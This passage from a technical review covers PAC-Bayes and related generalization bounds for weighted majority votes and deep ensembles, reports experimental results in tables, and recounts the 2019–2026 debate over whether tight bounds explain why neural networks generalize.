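In the margin bounds for boosting, ln n multiplies the complexity ratio and can make a bound 14 times larger. Here half of ln n is added to ln(2/δ) and the sum is divided by n, so the logarithm accounts for about 0.01. Seldin, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, notes that the sharper form of the PAC-Bayes theorem gives a tighter result. In this example it lowers the bound only from 0.152 to 0.150, because it does not change the factor of 4.

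With few voters and two labels, counting the possible voting rules can give a better bound. Ten voters with any weights can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ different voting rules, so the finite-class bound limits the true error of every weighted vote to its held-out error plus 0.060. If the vote errs on 4% of the held-out examples, its true error is bounded by 10%. But the exponent grows like the square of the number of voters, and with 24 voters the added term is already 0.14. The penalty in the tandem-loss bound grows only like the logarithm of the number of voters, and that bound covers any number of labels.

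### What the tandem loss is good for

Masegosa and colleagues tested the bound on random forests of 100 trees, using 16 data sets with between 3,000 and 70,000 examples. Each tree's resample leaves out some of the training examples, which can serve as held-out data for that tree. With equal weights, the factor-two bound was the tightest in most cases, and the tandem-loss bound was the tightest on five data sets. The tandem loss has the disadvantage of needing examples left out of both trees' resamples, which are only about 14% of the training set, compared with 37% for a single tree.

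Choosing the weights by minimizing the factor-two bound put all the weight on a few top trees, and the test error rose considerably on every data set. Minimizing the tandem-loss bound instead spread the weight over many trees, and the test error typically stayed the same or fell. The tandem-loss bound is therefore a better guide for choosing weights, even though the factor-two bound is often numerically tighter.

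A related inequality, the C-bound, uses both the tandem loss T and the members' average error L:

error of the vote ≤ (T − L²) / (T − L + 1/4), if L is below 1/2.

It is never larger than 4T, and it goes to zero as the number of members with independent errors grows, while 4T does not. But in the worked example, with L = 0.10, it only lowers the bound from 0.120 to 0.111. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) explains that earlier versions were impractical because the unknown quantities in the denominator make the bound hard to estimate and minimize, and it proposes a variant that addresses this. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) compares several variants on votes that mix five kinds of classifier, from decision trees to logistic regression. The best variants were competitive with the tandem-loss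 bound and sometimes tighter.

### Experiments on deep ensembles

Hauptvogel and Igel applied the tandem-loss bound to ensembles of neural networks on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, positive and negative film reviews from IMDB, and EyePACS, a set of retina photographs with or without signs of serious diabetic eye disease. They trained the ensemble members on the full training set. They then used half of the test set to choose each member's weight in the ensemble and compute the bound, and the other half to measure the error. Finally, they swapped the two halves and repeated these steps.

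The ensembles had between 8 and 40 separately trained networks. For the bounds, the members also included checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Hauptvogel and Igel report guaranteed accuracies, and the table converts them to errors:

| Network and data | Test error, one network | Test error, ensemble with equal weights | Test error, weighted vote with checkpoints | Bound, equal weights | Bound, optimized weights |
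|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN LSTM, IMDB | 15.1% | 12.8% | 12.6% | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 57.5% | 25.7% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 44.1% | 20.8% |
| WideResNet28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 20.6% | 16.7% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 25.5% | 20.6% | 20.9% | 100% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet28-10, CIFAR-100 | 20.2% | 17.0% | 17.1% | 82.8% | 72.3% |
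| ResNet50, EyePACS | 10.5% | 9.0% | 8.8% | 31.4% | 30.5% |

With optimized weights, all seven bounds are below the error rate of random guessing. However, the EyePACS bound is 30.5%, while a rule that always answers "healthy" would be wrong on only 19.2% of the test images, the share that show the disease.

Nearly all of the looseness comes from the factor 4. A quarter of each optimized bound is an upper limit on the tandem loss, and in all seven cases it is within 2.5 percentage points of the vote's test error. For ResNet20, a quarter of the bound is 6.4% and the test error is 6.2%. The factor cannot be dropped, because on IMDB and EyePACS the vote's test error is higher than a quarter of the bound.

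The factor-two bound would have been smaller for these ensembles, near 20% instead of 25.7%. Twice the error of a single ResNet20 is 16.4%, and estimating that error from 5,000 held-out images adds about four points. An ordinary held-out test gives a still smaller bound of about 7.9% for the ensemble with equal weights, including the 1.7 points that Hoeffding's inequality adds for 5,000 images.

Optimizing the weights tightened some bounds a lot, mostly by removing poor checkpoints. In a separate ResNet20 experiment that used only finished networks, optimization left the bound at 28.2%. Optimization also made little difference to the accuracy of finished networks, with test errors within 0.1 percentage points of those for equal weights. When Hauptvogel and Igel added checkpoints with equal weights, the error of the ResNet110 ensemble on CIFAR-100 rose from 20.6% to 22.0%, and optimizing the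 weights brought it back down to 20.7%.

The largest gain came from snapshot ensembles on IMDB. This method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during one training run and saves a network at the end of each cycle. With optimized weights, an ensemble of the final networks from eight runs had an error of 25.9%, and adding all their snapshots reduced it to 12.6%. The comparison with equal weights is somewhat unfair, because optimizing the weights used extra labeled data. Hauptvogel and Igel acknowledge this and recommend optimizing the weights when there is labeled data to spare.

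They also compared plain ensembles with Bayesian ones, which draw their members from the probability distribution over weights given the training data. Under standard conditions, that distribution concentrates around one model as the data grow, so the members become more alike and averaging cancels fewer of their errors. Plain ensembles matched the published Bayesian results on every data set. On CIFAR-100, a plain ensemble of 24 ResNet110 networks had an error 1.3 percentage points lower than a Bayesian ensemble of 10.

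### Training the members on the bound

Ortega and colleagues trained four networks jointly to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound that rewards diversity, and compared them with four networks trained separately. Joint training lowered the test error for a network with 50 hidden units that predicts wine quality and for LeNet5, a small image network. For ResNet20, it hardly increased diversity, and the test error was about the same or worse.

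They attribute this to ResNet20 fitting its training images almost perfectly. All members are then right on nearly every training example, so the average error and the diversity measured there are both close to zero, and training on the bound has nothing to optimize. The members do differ on new images, but this cannot be seen in the training data. They also measured how loose the inequality itself is. The version with the factor 4 was far above the actual test error of the votes, while a version with the factor 1, which is not a valid bound, came much closer.

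Hauptvogel and Igel present their results as contrary to these, but their networks are already trained, and they optimize only the ensemble weights, on data the networks have not seen. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds, but it would fail if the networks' own weights depended on the data used to compute the bound. The accuracy results are also closer than they seem, since optimizing the ensemble weights barely changed the error for fully trained networks.

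### Bounding the vote itself

*On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, September 2026) avoided the factors 2 and 4. It built on 2021 work by Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues, who put a probability distribution on whole sets of vote weights instead of on single voters. A PAC-Bayes theorem then bounds the average error of the resulting votes directly, but the guarantee covers only a predictor that draws new weights for every input.

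Bastian and colleagues draw the weights w once and keep them. Let P be the distribution over weights fixed in advance and Q the one learned from the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

kl(training error of the vote ‖ true error of the vote) ≤ ( ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where kl is the same comparison of two error rates as in the sharper PAC-Bayes theorem, and Q(w) and P(w) are the probability densities at the drawn weights. The voters must not depend on the n examples. For problems with several labels, Bastian and colleagues therefore split the training data in half and grew a random forest on each half. They chose each forest's vote weights on the half it had not seen. The bound then covers the average error of the two votes. These are the bounds at 95% confidence, averaged over ten runs:

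| Data set | Factor-two bound | Tandem-loss bound | Bound for the drawn votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendigits (handwritten digits) | 21.7% | 17.4% | 5.1% |
| MNIST | 47.2% | 44.8% | 16.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2% | 58.7% | 22.6% |
| Protein structures | vacuous | vacuous | 59.2% |

Fixing the weights costs little. On MNIST, the best bound for votes with freshly drawn weights was 15.9%.

A smaller bound did not always come with a lower test error. Bastian and colleagues also tested nine two-label data sets with decision stumps as voters. On Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, minimizing the new bound gave a guarantee of 26.8%, compared with 53.3% for the tandem loss. But the resulting vote had a test error of 24.1% in every run, while the vote from the tandem loss had 17.0%. A vote that always predicts the more common label would produce a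 constant error like this. On six of the other eight data sets, the new method had the lower test error.

The experiments did not include neural networks, but the theorem applies to any finite set of voters. For Hauptvogel and Igel's ResNet20 vote, with 5,000 held-out images and an error of 6.2%, the bound would be about 8.5% if ln(Q(w)/P(w)) were 10, compared with 25.7% from the tandem loss.

### An ensemble or one larger network

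An ensemble of 20 networks has 20 times as many weights as one of its members, so a fair comparison is with a single network of the same total size. Hauptvogel and Igel did not set out to make this comparison, but their results allow a rough one. A ResNet110 has about 1.7 million weights and a WideResNet28-10 about 36.5 million:

| Predictor | Total weights | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
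|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet110 | 1.7 million | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| 20 ResNet110s (24 on CIFAR-100) | 34 to 41 million | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| One WideResNet28-10 | 36.5 million | 3.9% | 20.2% |
| 24 WideResNet28-10s | 876 million | 3.3% | 17.0% |

At about the same total size, the single large network was slightly more accurate than the ensemble of small ones. Combining several large networks reduced the error further, so ensembling remains useful when a larger network is impractical or no longer helps. The two designs differ in more than size, and two data sets are not enough to establish whether a single large network is generally better.

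Ensembles may also perform better than the usual results suggest, because practitioners tune settings such as the stopping time for a single network and then reuse them for every member. Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead tuned the ensemble as a whole on image, graph, tabular and text data. This generally matched or improved on the results of tuning a single network, most clearly for the stopping time and for adjusting the networks' confidence. The best setting for a single network can be wrong for an ensemble, because an ensemble may do better with slightly less accurate members if their errors overlap less.

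For some network designs, averaging cancels almost no errors. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks for graph data, such as molecules or citation links, in which each layer mixes a point's features with those of its neighbors. Across three classification tasks, ensembles of five were only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more accurate than one network. They typically assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct labels, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. Ensembles of ten showed nearly the same pattern.

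Vieira and colleagues found that separately trained graph networks converge to very similar predictions, and they link this to the smoothing caused by mixing neighbors' features. When members agree this closely, the tandem loss is almost equal to the average error. The vote's error is also close to the average error, while the factor-two bound is twice the average error and the tandem-loss bound is about four times.

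## 2019–2026: The dispute over whether a tight bound is an explanation

An ordinary held-out test gives a smaller error guarantee than any published bound for neural networks. Researchers who study these bounds therefore also claim that a good bound explains why a network generalizes, because it identifies the property that keeps the error low. Lotfi and colleagues put this claim in the title of their 2022 paper. Critics reply that a bound can come close to the test error for reasons that have little to do with why the network works.

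### Five tests of an explanation

Between them, the papers in this dispute use five tests for a quantity that supposedly explains generalization:

- If one network generalizes better than another, the quantity should be lower for the better network.
- As the training set grows, the quantity should fall roughly as fast as the test error.
- It should be lower for easy data than for hard data, and highest for random labels.
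- It should barely move when a change in training leaves the network's predictions alone.
- If an experimenter changes the quantity directly, the test error should change too.

A held-out test passes all five because it measures the error directly, but it doesn't explain the error. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore places a useful theory between two extremes. The VC dimension depends on almost no details of the data or the training, and it wrongly predicts what happens when a network gets wider or deeper. A held-out error rate is precise, but it depends on every detail of one network and one data set, so it can't be used to predict the error of another network. A theory should give up some precision to depend on fewer details. Jiang and colleagues similarly allow a measure to use the trained network, the optimizer and the training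 data, but not a validation set.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Margin bounds had already failed the ranking test in boosting, where they favored AdaBoost over the more accurate LightGBM. Jiang and colleagues ran the test on a large scale for neural networks. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, optimizer, depth, width, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, and repeated runs and a second data set of house-number photographs (SVHN) brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training at the same low loss each time, because otherwise the remaining loss would have predicted the generalization gap by itself.

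They scored each measure by the share of network pairs it ordered correctly minus the share it ordered incorrectly. A perfect measure scores 1, and one that orders pairs at random scores 0. A second score compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings, which guards against measures that succeed for a trivial reason. A measure that ordered networks by depth, and at random when their depths were equal, would get 0.36 on the first score but 0.11 on the second.

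| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed, average | Only depth changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Spectral-norm bound, similar to the 2017 one | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Inverse of the training margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
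| The true gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The spectral-norm bound ordered only 23% of all network pairs correctly by generalization gap, far worse than guessing. Deeper networks had larger bounds but smaller gaps. Stronger dropout usually narrows the gap, but the norms grew as dropout increased. Sharpness, which measures how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%, did best. It is closely related to PAC-Bayes bounds, which are also smaller for networks that tolerate changes to their weights. When only one setting changed, sharpness ranked networks about as well as a noisy measurement of the true gap.

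Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to the averages because a theory that is right on average can still be wrong every time one particular change is made, and such failures show what the theory is missing. They compared pairs of set-ups that differed in one setting, trained ten networks for each set-up, and discarded comparisons in which the difference in test error was within the noise. They scored each of 24 measures by its worst comparison, using more than 1.6 million rankings.

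Every measure made the wrong prediction every time in at least one comparison. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. Most measures failed to predict the effect of depth in most comparisons. One PAC-Bayes measure based on flatness predicted the effect of going from depth 3 to 4 but failed from 4 to 5, and almost all of its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfit badly. Width had little effect on the networks themselves, with only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showing a difference larger than the noise.

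Worst-case scoring is harsh because a measure that fails in one comparison out of a thousand gets the same mark as one that fails in half of them. The paper therefore also reports how each measure does in 90% of the comparisons, and a few PAC-Bayes measures do fairly well there. Neither study tests numerical tightness, since most of the measures are bounds without their constants or quantities that only resemble a bound. The results concern whether the measures vary with the error, not how close a bound comes to it.

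### Compression and the preference for simple solutions

Lotfi and colleagues argued that compressibility alone can explain many features of generalization in neural networks. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a coauthor, later widened the argument in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He maintains that the supposedly strange behavior of deep networks also appears in much simpler models, and that theorists have had the tools to explain it for decades.

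Wilson's main example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, fitted with a penalty of 2ʲ · w² for a coefficient w on xʲ. A coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x and 1,024 if it is on x¹⁰. Given points on a straight line, the model returns a straight line, because higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. Given pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits the noise perfectly. The model can memorize anything, like the networks of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, but it does well on data with a simple pattern. Wilson calls this preference for some solutions, which rules out none, a soft inductive bias.

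The matching theorem is a small change to the finite-class bound. Classifier h gets the share P(h) · δ of the failure probability instead of an equal share, where the numbers P(h) are fixed before training and add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If P(h) again depends on the length of h's compressed description, then with 50,000 training images the bound adds 0.24 to the training error of a network that compresses to one kilobyte, and 0.75 if it compresses to ten.

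The bound passes the random-label test, because a network that has memorized random labels does not compress. Wilson also reports that it follows double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. In the second descent, larger networks fit the training data equally well but compress better. He attributes this to the volume of flat regions of good solutions, where small changes to the weights do little harm. As the number of weights grows, these regions take up a larger share of all the solutions that fit. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the loss was low, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. If he is right, SGD helps generalization but is not essential to it.

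Critics object that the bounds describe unrealistically compressed copies of the networks. Wilson replies that networks trained in a small subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals, that compressibility is itself informative, and that the recent bounds for language models do not rely on such subspaces. His reply is weaker for image classification, because the 16.6% CIFAR-10 bound he cites as surprisingly tight uses a prior trained on part of the data. The bound is therefore close to a held-out test and measures little compression.

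Wilson acknowledges that nobody knows exactly why larger networks favor solutions that compress better. This leaves a large question open, because explaining why a network generalizes now requires explaining why it is compressible.

### Changes that leave the predictions alone

Zhang and Louis note that modest changes in training usually have little effect on a network's test error, and they ask whether the measures are equally stable. The path norm looked like a strong candidate in the 2019 comparison, where it scored 0.93 when only depth changed, but it scored only 0.15 when the optimizer changed and 0.05 when the learning rate changed. Given those two low scores, it was not a complete surprise that its value changed a millionfold between optimizers and learning rates on pictures of clothing.

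They also tracked the path norm during training. A good measure should level off once a network fits every training image. With SGD, the path norm of a ResNet-50 stayed near 500 and then fell slowly. With Adam at the same learning rate, it rose from about 0.01 to 1 and kept rising after the network had fit all the training images, while the test error stayed on a similar scale. This is probably because training can still lower the loss after a perfect fit by scaling up the network's scores, which doesn't change its predictions.

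Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by ten does not change the output. In the same paper, Zhang and Louis prove that for these networks, a run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay has a matching run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay varies over time. The two runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights of one can be larger by any factor. A measure that depends on the size of the weights then assigns very different values to identical predictors.

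One objection is that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer influences which solution training finds. Zhang and Louis agree for cases where the predictions change, but they object to measures that move by orders of magnitude when the predictions and the test error do not. Another objection is that better versions exist, which normalize for scale or measure the distance from the starting weights. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested such versions too and still found reversals after mild changes.

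However, a measure can easily be stable without predicting generalization. Parameter counts are almost perfectly stable in their table of instability scores, but in the 2019 comparison the parameter count ranked networks worse than guessing.

### More data and harder data

A subtler failure of PAC-Bayes measures of the weights is that they can miss differences in difficulty between tasks. Zhang and Louis trained the same architecture on MNIST digits, on images of clothing and on CIFAR-10. The test errors differed greatly, and as the training set grew they fell fastest for the digits and slowest for CIFAR-10. A leading PAC-Bayes measure from the 2019 comparison gave nearly identical curves for all three, though it reacted much less to the choice of optimizer than the path norm did.

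They then took apart the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues. Two things stood out:

- The compressed network's training error was large, and it rose with the sample size until it was close to the compressed network's test error.
- The KL divergence, which measures the length of the description, stayed almost flat as the sample grew, and it was about the same for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The bound is close to the test error mostly because the compressed network makes many mistakes on its training data. Ordinary networks make almost none, and the original puzzle was why their test error is still low. A network with a few thousand parameters and 50,000 training examples is no longer overparameterized, so classical theory is enough to explain why its training and test errors agree.

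The flat divergence is less damaging than it sounds, because when the number of trained parameters is fixed, the code for them has about the same length whatever the data. Lotfi and colleagues chose that number separately for each data set, so the description could grow for harder tasks, and their bound became vacuous when they shuffled the labels.

Zhang and Louis compare these measures with a bound that never looks at the trained weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes the idea behind it, and it follows from the PAC-Bayes theorem in a few steps:

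1. Let P be the distribution over functions that results from drawing a network's weights at random.
2. Let p be the probability that such a random network gets all n training labels right.
3. Let Q be P restricted to the networks that do. Each of them is 1/p times as likely under Q as under P, so KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/p).
4. The training error of Q is zero, so the sharper form of the theorem gives

true error of Q ≤ 1 − exp( −(ln(1/p) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

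With 10,000 examples, two labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 18% if ln(1/p) is 2,000. For random labels, p is on average 2^−10,000, because the probabilities of all 2^10,000 possible labelings add up to 1. The bound is then 50%, the error rate of guessing. In both cases p is extremely small, and the bound depends on ln(1/p) divided by the number of examples.

On two-label versions of the three data sets, this bound was close to the test error, ranked the data sets correctly and fell at about the right rates. It also rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels, whereas a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the path norm's response to corruption. These results are the best evidence in the dispute that a bound can follow the difficulty of the data, and they fit Wilson's view that a preference for simple functions exists before training.

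The objections to the bound are serious, and Zhang and Louis accept most of them. They estimate p with a Gaussian process, which models the outputs of extremely wide random networks. The estimate leaves out feature learning, the way a network of ordinary width adapts its internal representation to the task, which matters a great deal on some data. The guarantee covers a random function drawn from Q, not the trained network. The bound also does not depend on the optimizer by construction, so it passes the stability test automatically and cannot explain why one training recipe works better than another. They describe it as a calibration tool and recommend repeating the tests where the Gaussian process is a poor model.

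### Destroying the class geometry

None of these comparisons directly changes the supposed cause, which Göring and colleagues tried to do in 2026. Their bound relies on class geometry, meaning that the network places images of the same category near one another. They wanted to know whether this causes good generalization or is a side effect.

They trained networks with six layers of 1,024 units on the house-number images. To the usual loss they added a penalty, at every hidden layer, on the similarity between the representations of two training images with the same label. Similarity is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so the penalty pushes the representations of images of the same digit towards being perpendicular. The penalty does not restrict the network's answers, and a large enough network can satisfy it and still classify every training image correctly.

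With each of four activation functions, training accuracy stayed near 100% while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten digits. The nearest-neighbor classifier, which depends on the class geometry, got worse as test accuracy fell. The collapse came at different times for different activation functions.

These networks were trained on correct labels, unlike the networks that memorized random labels in the 2016 experiments. They had the same data and architecture as a network that generalizes, and they reached the same training accuracy. A bound that uses only this information must therefore allow for an error near 90% in every case. In practice, this includes the function-space bound. Its value depends on the data and the architecture, so it is the same for a network trained with the penalty and one trained without it. The theorem is still true, because it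 covers a typical random network that fits the data, but it does not distinguish between the two trained networks.

The experiment by Göring and colleagues establishes that training can push a network into memorizing correct labels, and that the clusters disappear when this happens. This is weaker than their conclusion that class geometry is a cause of generalization. They measure class geometry by the error of a nearest-neighbor classifier, built from the same network, on held-out images with known labels. This measure is itself a test error, so Jiang and colleagues' rule against validation data would exclude it. The penalty also changes every hidden layer at once, and it may do damage in other ways. A stronger test would improve the class geometry of a network that memorizes and check whether its test error falls.

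### What worst-case theory still explains

Defenders of worst-case bounds make narrower claims than they did before 2016. When critics call the bounds vacuous, a standard reply is that the constants are far from optimal and that the bounds are meant to identify the right dependencies or suggest new algorithms. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues report this reply but point out that many bounds also get the dependencies wrong, including some that grow with the size of the training set. Jiang and colleagues value bounds for a different reason: a proof can establish that a quantity limits the error, which no correlation can do, although this helps only if the bound is below the error rate of guessing.

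The best case for the older theory is an example in the 2020 paper, about support vector machines, which separate two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Which explanation is right depends on the range of situations that one wants to cover:

- With 100 features and a million examples, the VC bound for a perfect fit is about 0.001 if the constants are 1. Every boundary that separates the training data is good, and the width of the gap is beside the point.
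- If the machine predicts equally well as one adds millions of features, the VC dimension cannot be the reason. A bound based on the width of the gap, which does not mention the number of features, can be.
- One can also write a valid bound in terms of the length of the learned weight vector, and it may even match the error. But doubling the weights after training doubles their length without changing a single prediction, so the length cannot be what causes the error.

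Boosting with a small base class resembles the 100-feature machine. When the margins are large, even the worst vote has low error, so nothing more about the algorithm is needed to explain why boosting does well. This reasoning does not extend to large neural networks. Zhao similarly describes the field as several partly overlapping programs, each of which identifies a real mechanism under its own assumptions. For instance, a uniform convergence bound can be valid but loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

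### A theory of average behavior

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue for shifting the goal from worst-case guarantees to accurate predictions of average behavior. They want a "learning mechanics" that would predict the typical course of training from its ingredients, as physics predicts the motion of a system. They say the theory should start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and state where it stops applying.

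Their examples are small successes of this kind. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size of SGD while halving the number of steps leaves the path of training nearly unchanged, as a mathematical model of SGD's noise predicts. Another theory predicts how to rescale a network's settings as its layers get wider. In an experiment with language models, the best learning rate fell with width under the usual scaling but stayed nearly constant under the theory's scaling. Engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one.

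Simon and colleagues think something like the compression account will probably hold, but they ask how the architecture and the training process produce the compression, and when they fail to. Similarly, they say that the statistical view that networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions still needs an explanation of where the bias comes from, and that the answer will depend on specific properties of networks and natural data. This agrees with Gastpar and colleagues' conclusion that a tight bound for large networks has to use information about both the algorithm and the data.

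Wilson therefore disagrees with Simon and colleagues less about the facts than about where an explanation may stop. Wilson holds that a network that fits the data and has a short description must generalize, and that the theorem guaranteeing this is the explanation. Simon and colleagues think an explanation must also cover why the network has a short description. Their position has the advantage that its predictions can fail in an experiment, whereas a valid bound can only turn out to be loose.

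So far, though, learning mechanics predicts much more about how training behaves than about the final error. Any theory of generalization would have to solve two of the open problems that Simon and colleagues list. One is to find the precise notion of complexity, if there is one, that training minimizes. The other concerns the regular rate at which a model's loss falls as its size, data and computing power grow. Researchers can measure this rate, but no theory can yet predict it reliably in realistic settings. Göring and colleagues propose that the program also derive from the dynamics of training how SGD comes to group images of the same category together.
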